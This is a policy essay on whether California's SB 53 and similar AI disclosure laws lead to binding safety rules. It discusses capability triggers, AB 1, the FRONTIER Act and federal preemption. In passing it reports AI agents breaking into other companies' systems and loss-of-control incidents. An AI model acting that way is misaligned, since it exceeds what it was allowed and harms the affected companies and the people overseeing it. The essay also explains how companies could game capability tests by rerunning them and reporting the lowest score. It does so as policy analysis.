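Company reports did not produce a safety rule by themselves in any of these cases. Evidence led to action most reliably where an official already had the power to act and somebody could force a decision, as at the FDA. The 1935 study of investment trusts is the closest of these examples to what SB 53's supporters want. But Congress ordered that study and gave investigators the power to demand records, so it didn't depend on what the trusts chose to file.

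### Connecting evidence to action

Legislators can specify in law how evidence leads to action, usually through scheduled reviews, triggers, delegated rulemaking and expiry dates.

A scheduled review puts the question of whether disclosure is still enough back on the agenda, even when nobody in power wants to discuss it. California reviews SB 53's definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, but this review concerns only which models and developers the act covers. The Department of Technology therefore has no duty to ask whether disclosure is still enough. The process is also slow. The department stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, and an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, nineteen months later. Opponents of a rule can also exploit reviews, by insisting on waiting for the next one or by using each one to weaken the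 law.

A capability trigger specifies in advance what will happen when a model can do a particular thing. It lets people agree on a response before they know which company it will hurt. Under SB 53, though, large developers set their own thresholds, so a developer whose model is approaching a threshold can raise the threshold and publish a justification. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also choose their own risk tiers, but they may go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable under their own criteria.

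Even a trigger that the state sets can fail if the company controls the test. Suppose a law requires stronger safeguards once a model succeeds in at least 20% of attempts at a simulated cyberattack, and a model's true success rate is 25%. If the company makes only 20 attempts, the model has about a 23% chance of scoring below the trigger. If the company can run that test three times and report the lowest score, the chance rises to about 53%. With a single test of 200 attempts, the chance would be about 4%. The law therefore has to set the number of attempts as well as the threshold, and require the company to report every result.

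Delegated rulemaking lets an agency change the rules without waiting for the legislature. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold this way, unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. New York can add reporting requirements by regulation, but not safety standards, and California's SB 53 delegates almost no rulemaking power.

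Delegating rulemaking to an agency isn't always fast. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office found that the federal workplace safety agency had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard. Courts can overturn a rule if the agency has exceeded its authority, and companies have more time and money to lobby an obscure office than most citizens do. A legislature can reduce these risks by defining what evidence the agency needs and letting it issue temporary orders in an emergency.

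An expiry date forces legislators to renew a law or lose it. This can be useful when they aren't sure the law will work, but it favors whoever benefits from inaction. The federal ban on certain assault weapons, passed in 1994, ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. If a disclosure law expired during a political deadlock, officials would lose the evidence it provided as well as its rules.

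Chemical companies usually gained when the EPA delayed its rules, but a 1984 hazardous waste law gave them a reason to want the agency to finish. Congress required the EPA to set treatment standards for waste going to landfills. If the agency missed the final deadline in May 1990, the law would automatically ban dumping the remaining types of untreated waste. The EPA completed the last standards on time, after years of missing other deadlines. A frontier AI law could similarly apply a strict temporary standard from a fixed date unless officials replaced it with a better one. The temporary standard would have to be tolerable, because it might take effect.

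| Device | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Yearly recommendations on definitions | Yearly incident summaries from 2028 | Regular reviews of the Code and the act |
| Capability trigger | Set and changed by each large developer | Same approach as California | Set by each signatory, with duties attached |
| Delegated rulemaking | Almost none | Reporting requirements only | Compute threshold and some other terms |
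| Expiry date | None for the main duties | None for the main duties | The Commission's delegated powers run for five years and renew unless Parliament or the Council objects |

### California's move toward safety rules

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. By September Governor Newsom was asking for measures he had vetoed two years earlier. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom was responding to growing public alarm about the summer's break-ins by AI agents. A researcher had also just resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology could "kill all humans", and former colleagues had publicly agreed.

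California Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. He gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law on at least four subjects: evaluators stationed inside large developers, independent verification of the documents developers must file, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a definition of reportable incidents that covers loss of control. The order also sped up work on SB 813 and AB 1405, the two new auditing laws. Four outside advisers joined five days later (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026): the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, the philosopher Rob Reich, and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer.

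The agency's report, which the Governor of California released on 18 November, went beyond those four subjects. It recommended that the state set mandatory baseline safety standards for all AI companies, to replace the standards each company chooses for itself. Independent testing would cover training and development as well as release. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

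The report also recommended a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This would be a much bigger change than a power to shut down models that have already become dangerous, because it would limit how a company does its research before anything has gone wrong. Officials would need to know how much of that research AI already does, and companies now give the state this information only in general summaries, if at all.

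On 1 December Newsom announced plans for another executive order, so that agencies could start preparing for laws the legislature hadn't yet passed. He wanted a special session, in which new laws can take effect sooner, but had only weeks left in office. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) quotes Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who called the November report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law".

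#### The December bills

Legislators introduced 21 AI bills when the new session opened on 7 December, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). The most important for SB 53 is Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53 as described in her *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026). *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that supports the bill, adds that AB 1 would lower the compute threshold tenfold and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

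| Subject | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Test for a large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Harm that counts as catastrophic | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | One death or serious injury |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
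| Outside evaluators | None required | Assigned by the state to work inside large developers |
| Emergency powers | None | The Office of Emergency Services could suspend a model's training, use or release |

AB 1 would fix several of SB 53's weaknesses. A new laboratory with plenty of money but no revenue would count as large, and the summer's break-ins would be reportable. The state would assign evaluators, so a developer couldn't pick a lenient one. The Office of Emergency Services could also order a company to disclose information about an incident, so officials wouldn't have to rely on SB 53's "short and plain statement". But the office would have to decide within hours whether to stop a model that hospitals or banks might be using, and in August one of its officials thought the Hugging Face attack didn't need to be reported. The office would need many more technical staff to use these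 powers well.

A second bill, SB 27 by State Senator Josh Becker, ties disclosure to rules more directly. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), developers would publish monthly, externally verified reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and serving customers. The Office of Emergency Services could then limit computing power for frontier research, require a minimum share for safety work, or delay the use of new models to automate frontier research. Because the reports would cover the same uses of computing power that the rules restrict, officials could see whether a limit was working.

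A binding minimum gives companies a reason to relabel how they use computing power. If the state required 20% of computing power to go to risk reduction, a company that used 12% might reclassify some ordinary testing to make up the difference. Companies have much less reason to do this while they only have to publish the figures. SB 27's verifiers would therefore have to check the categories as well as the totals.

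Neither bill can advance until the legislature returns in January 2027, and a proposed three-year federal ban on state laws about AI development could block parts of both.

### Amodei's change of position

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was one of the best-known supporters of requiring transparency first. Under Anthropic's 2025 proposal, a developer would write its own safety framework, name an executive responsible for it and certify that it had complied. The attorney general could seek penalties for material violations, but only after the company had thirty days to correct the problem. Officials would have no power to stop a model. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still wanted to start with transparency laws, and expected them to reveal which risks needed more specific legislation later.

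Amodei went much further in the autumn. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed binding legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks, allow outside testing and host evaluators in their laboratories. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

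His change was less sudden than the essays make it look. Anthropic had called in June for mandatory independent evaluators and a lower compute threshold, before the break-ins at Hugging Face and before the company found its own. He could also see internal evidence of faster progress that the public couldn't. In a sense this fits the transparency-first argument, since new evidence persuaded someone to support stricter rules. But he had access to that evidence because he runs the company, and didn't need a disclosure law to get it.

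Critics questioned his motives and his standing to propose the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Trump called the talk of a slowdown a "conspiracy", according to Kuang. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, found policymakers divided over how to respond to the September essay.

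The objection about self-interest has some force. If every company must wait 75 days between generations of models, a company that is four months ahead stays four months ahead, unless its rivals use the time to copy it. The leader may also design rules that it already meets. But such rules would impose expenses and restrictions on the leading companies that smaller ones would avoid. Mowshowitz makes this point about the California bills, whose main restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories. Karpf's question about who should decide is easier to answer for a law than for an agreement among companies, because legislators can change the parts of Amodei's proposals that suit Anthropic and give enforcement to someone else.

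### What moved California

Bauer-Kahan was able to introduce AB 1 only 80 days after Newsom's order, partly because SB 53 already existed. The drafters could amend its definitions, reporting office and list of required documents, which other states had copied. The state had also begun to hire people who had studied SB 53 closely. One of them, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* with Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

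There is much less evidence that the reports SB 53 requires changed anyone's mind. Newsom's order cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, agents that hacked other companies, and calls from industry leaders for stricter regulation. It cites no findings from a safety framework, a transparency report or a confidential summary of internal risk. Officials may have learned something from the confidential summaries that they couldn't repeat in public. But the state's first public summary of incidents and the Department of Technology's first recommendations weren't due until 2027, so legislators proposed a new compute threshold before the review meant to inform it was finished.

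Most of the ideas also predated the evidence. SB 1047 included a shutdown requirement and outside audits in 2024. ARI argued in November 2025, before SB 53 took effect, that officials who learned of an imminent catastrophe would need emergency powers to respond. The events of 2026 made these proposals politically possible, and the legislature could have adopted them without any reports. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told CalMatters that the risks had become "so much more tangible" since 2024. Newsom maintains that his veto of SB 1047 was right at the time.

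The incidents probably mattered most, but people had to hear about them. Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so that story would have come out in some form anyway. Anthropic's four break-ins might well have stayed unknown, since the company found them by searching its own records. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, much of what is known about the recent loss-of-control incidents came from companies' voluntary reports. Voluntary disclosure therefore provided much of the information that mandatory disclosure was supposed to provide. The threat of regulation may have made the companies more forthcoming, though nobody can measure how much.

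SB 53's failure to clearly cover the Hugging Face attack exposed a specific gap in the law. Before the summer, critics could only predict that its definition of an incident was too narrow. Then a state official told legislators that the attack, the best-known AI incident of the year, didn't meet the threshold. AB 1 closes that gap. Legislatures can learn from a flawed law in this way, but only if someone outside its reporting system reveals what it missed.

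Politics affected the timing. Newsom was about to leave office and was likely to run for president in 2028, and he consistently contrasted his actions with Trump's. The industry had fought SB 1047 hard in 2024, but by September 2026 the heads of several leading laboratories had endorsed a slowdown, and some OpenAI employees publicly supported the December bills. This support made it safer for politicians to change their positions. The companies may still oppose the final text, especially limits on how they use their own computing power.

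## Recognizing when disclosure is standing in for safety rules

Governor Newsom asked for safety rules less than nine months after SB 53 took effect, but other disclosure laws have hardly changed in a decade. Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on what they do to keep forced labor out of their supply chains. A company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps. In 2019 an official review estimated that about 40% of the companies covered weren't complying at all. The government promised in 2020 to specify what the statements must contain, but ten years after the act passed it still hadn't changed the law.

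A disclosure law is likely to stall before it leads to safety rules if nobody uses the reports, legislators have set no date for reconsidering the law, or the regulator has too few staff. Other warning signs are that developers can weaken their own promises or that the law stops other governments from adopting stricter rules.

### Reports that change nothing

A legislator can ask the office that receives the reports how many arrived, how many were read by someone with technical training, how many questions the office sent back, and how often it acted on the answers. If six developers each file a summary every quarter and the office asks no questions about the 24 it receives in a year, it probably isn't learning much, because even a good summary leaves out details that an expert would want.

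There is little public evidence that California uses the reports it receives, and Newsom's September order didn't cite them. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports, but not their summaries of internal risk. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill before the US House, would require a federal official to review both. Companies would also have to send that official an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

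### Empty reviews and empty offices

A review date is useful only if the reviewers can recommend or make the changes that matter. California's yearly review doesn't meet this standard because it covers only definitions. The FRONTIER Act would require yearly reviews of the minimum rules for safety frameworks, and a review of the coverage thresholds at least every two years. But officials could only raise the thresholds, and only Congress could lower them. The compute threshold probably needs to be lowered, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it.

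Staffing is easier to check, because budgets and job advertisements are usually public. Each year, an office with three analysts could manage only about five assessments like the one METR did of Anthropic.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had released a longer draft in June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *Congress Should Do Something*, an analysis by a LawAI researcher (Bullock, 2026), reports that the draft authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The FRONTIER Act instead gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce and authorizes no specific sum. Its fees would cover only the cost of registering large developers, though Congress could still fund the office through an ordinary spending bill. Money may not be enough, however. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety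 concerns.

### Frameworks that developers can weaken

SB 53 gives a large developer thirty days to publish and justify a change to its framework, so the change can take effect before the public hears of it and without anyone's approval.

Suppose a company finds on 1 June that a new model has crossed a danger threshold that requires stronger security. It could raise the threshold on 2 June, release the model on 5 June, and publish the revised framework on 2 July. It would still have to summarize its risk assessment at release and couldn't lie about what it had done, but it would apparently have complied with its own framework throughout.

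Leading companies have already loosened their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to reduce its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones, though it promised to acknowledge this publicly. It also removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks. The next month, days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that would apply to the model so that it no longer covered theft by some employees who already had access to the systems that handle the weights.

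Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The company dropped that commitment, arguing that a pause wouldn't help if less careful competitors kept training, and promised regular risk reports instead, some with outside review. It thus replaced a limit on its own conduct with more disclosure. The reports have been useful, since METR's reviews of them exposed real weaknesses, but they can't stop a training run.

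A company that promises little has no need to weaken its framework later. Bullock writes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones framework" that describes its practices in general terms.

Some revisions are improvements, because a company that learns its test is useless should replace it. One way to judge a revision is to check whether it would allow a release that the old version would have stopped. If it would, the company should explain what it learned that makes the release safe. A justification that only mentions competitors does not provide that explanation.

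The FRONTIER Act copies California's thirty-day rule but would also have a regulator set minimum requirements for every framework. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further: regulators could change the technical requirements as safety research improves, but could never accept a lower margin of safety than before. A simpler improvement would be to require the justification thirty days before a change takes effect.

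### Disclosure laws that block stronger ones

Congress can bar states from regulating a subject, a power called preemption. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, with almost no federal requirements to replace them. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The main proposals of 2026 combine preemption with federal duties, so legislators have to decide whether those duties justify what the states would lose.

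#### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In return, developers would have faced federal disclosure duties and outside audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the draft turned "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling.

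It is unclear how much the draft would have blocked because, as Bullock points out, no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating". He expects courts to look at a state law's effect as well as its wording, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned the sale of meat from pigs too weak to walk, and the Court decided that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do.

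By that reasoning, Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have displaced California's training-data law and Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have displaced state chatbot laws that companies can obey only by changing how they train a model.

Bullock worried most about laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029. California signed SB 53 and 14 months later introduced AB 1, a bill that would replace much of it. A three-year freeze would last more than twice as long. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrowed the preemption.

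#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. The House referred it to two committees that day and had taken no further action by early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

The bill goes well beyond disclosure. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists minimum rules for frameworks, yearly audits for large developers, and ongoing assessment of the largest developers by government-licensed organizations. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days at first, then for renewable 90-day periods. Losing control of a model would be a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would probably have covered the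 summer's break-ins.

The bill is weaker when an assessor finds a company's safeguards inadequate but the danger isn't imminent. The company must describe within fourteen days the actions it has taken or "intends to take." The bill sets penalties for refusing access or failing to file reports, but not for failing the assessment. Officials would have to write rules on when a company must correct a problem, and those rules would largely determine whether the assessments reduce risk.

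The sponsors narrowed the preemption to three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. But they also dropped the three-year limit, so it would be permanent unless Congress repealed it. Trahan's office says the preemption is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois.

The bill could leave a state with the power to act but without the evidence it needs. State shutdown orders aren't among the three subjects, so California might be able to keep the emergency powers proposed in AB 1. But it would probably lose its own incident reports and the evaluators that AB 1 would place inside companies. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports, but under AB 1 the Office of Emergency Services would have to decide whether to stop a model.

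#### Other federal proposals

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Ten days later, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford announced a bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

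In an earlier letter published by the Office of Senator Britt, the same four senators called model and system cards the closest thing AI has to nutrition labels. But food companies also have to obey safety rules, so the comparison doesn't support stopping at disclosure. A bill limited to disclosure could still be a useful first step, provided its final text left states free to go further.

A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked on 16 October. It would require outside evaluators, but *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that they could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To stop a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, users and the public. The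 draft would displace state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

Hashim says the draft's provisions on company security and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs admitted that the draft's preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

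ARI's blueprint, by contrast, would let states set stricter rules. Meeting a federal requirement would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal one covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well.

| Proposal | Status | Duties beyond disclosure | Effect on state law | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Outside audits, with no clear duty to act on them | Blocks laws specifically regulating AI development | Preemption ends after three years |
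| FRONTIER Act | In House committees; no action from July to early September 2026 | Minimum framework rules, audits, licensed assessors, emergency orders | Blocks state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | None |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Duty of care, power to block models | Overrides state AI laws | Unclear |
| Senate disclosure bill | Announced 24 September 2026 | A disclosure measure, enforced by the FTC | Unclear | Unclear |
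| Anthropic's draft | Leaked October 2026, under revision | Outside evaluators, security measures, court orders to block models | Blocks state frontier laws and state suspensions of models | Unclear |
| ARI's blueprint | Proposal, August 2026 | Binding standards, government examinations, emergency orders | States may go further | Everything ends after nine years unless Congress renews it |

Which provisions expire matters as much as when they expire. Under the Great American AI Act draft, only the limit on the states would have expired, so power would have returned to the states if Congress did nothing. Under ARI's blueprint, the federal safety standards would expire too. A legislature worried about stalling should let the preemption expire and keep the duties in place.

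Supporters of preemption have a reasonable complaint about conflicting state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute on Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, Londono (2026) argues that experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The three state frontier laws are so similar that the cost is probably still small, but it would grow if California passed AB 1 and other states didn't.

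Bullock adds that federal agencies have far more capacity than any state to write and enforce technical rules. He also thinks federal officials will act even without a new law. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders, so they could not improvise in such cases.

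### The dispute over disclosure-only laws

Critics make two arguments against laws that require only disclosure. One is that such laws don't require anyone to reduce a risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026 that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. SB 53 plainly doesn't require developers to reduce risks, and its supporters mostly accept this.

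The other argument is that a weak law reduces the pressure for a strong one. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested a similar idea in 2019 with climate policy. People were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a much milder measure, which enrolled households in green energy by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the milder measure would achieve. Legislators can apply this to AI by stating that a disclosure law doesn't make any model safe.

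The evidence from the states is mixed. California's weaker law, SB 53, gave New York an easy compromise, and New York replaced its prohibition on releasing unreasonably dangerous models with text modeled on it. But California began moving toward safety rules within a year, though probably more because of the break-ins by AI agents than because of SB 53.

Defenders answer that disclosure is the right place to start when a technology is changing quickly. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, made this case in October 2026 and also argued that disclosure laws make companies' voluntary commitments enforceable. That is a gain, but under SB 53 a commitment is enforceable only until the company changes it.

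Representative Don Beyer has proposed a separate bill under which the FTC would set disclosure requirements for the largest models. Some supporters of disclosure also expect it to improve companies' behavior. An ARI spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that transparency encourages companies to "race to the top" on safety (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*). ARI therefore supports new disclosure laws and, without contradiction, argues that they aren't enough.

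Others fear that reporting duties will keep growing, and the FRONTIER Act gives them some reason to. On its usual schedule, one of the largest developers would produce or commission at least ten documents a year: four summaries of internal risk, a compliance audit, two outside assessments, two responses to those assessments and a registration statement. Reports on new models and incidents would be extra. Companies with billions of dollars in revenue can afford this, but the regulator has to read it all. If officials respond to each new problem by asking for another report, without ever using the last one to make a decision, both the critics and the companies have good reason to object.

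Calling a law a first step doesn't settle whether it is standing in for safety rules. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that it "is only the first step" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). When a sponsor says this, legislators can ask what the next step is and write a date for it into the bill.

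### When disclosure makes conduct worse

Disclosure can also make people behave worse. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of the coins in a jar. The volunteers saw the jar briefly and from a distance, so an adviser who had examined it more closely suggested an estimate to them. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and others if it was high.

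Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know about the conflict of interest, and about $24 when they did. The estimators discounted the advice after learning of the conflict, but by less than the advisers had inflated it. As a result, advisers earned more and estimators earned less when the conflict was disclosed.

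Cain and his colleagues suggested two explanations. Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the estimators to discount their advice. They may also have felt that exaggerating was more acceptable once they had given a warning, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. An AI company could similarly feel freer to release a risky model because its system card had described the risk.

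The experiment is weak evidence that companies do this. The volunteers played for small sums and didn't have to worry about lawsuits, regulators or losing customers. The advisers also disclosed a motive, whereas a system card discloses facts about a product that can help other people protect themselves.

The finding applies more directly to auditors, who give advice while the company they are judging pays them. Disclosing this payment might make an auditor more lenient, and readers may not discount the report enough. In later experiments, published in 2014, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that disclosure worked better when advisers could refuse the conflict of interest, because disclosure led more of them to refuse it. An auditor can't easily do that if the developer is the only possible customer. ARI's blueprint would address this by having a regulator-run fund pay outside assessors and,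 eventually, having the government choose one of the two assessors for each kind of risk.
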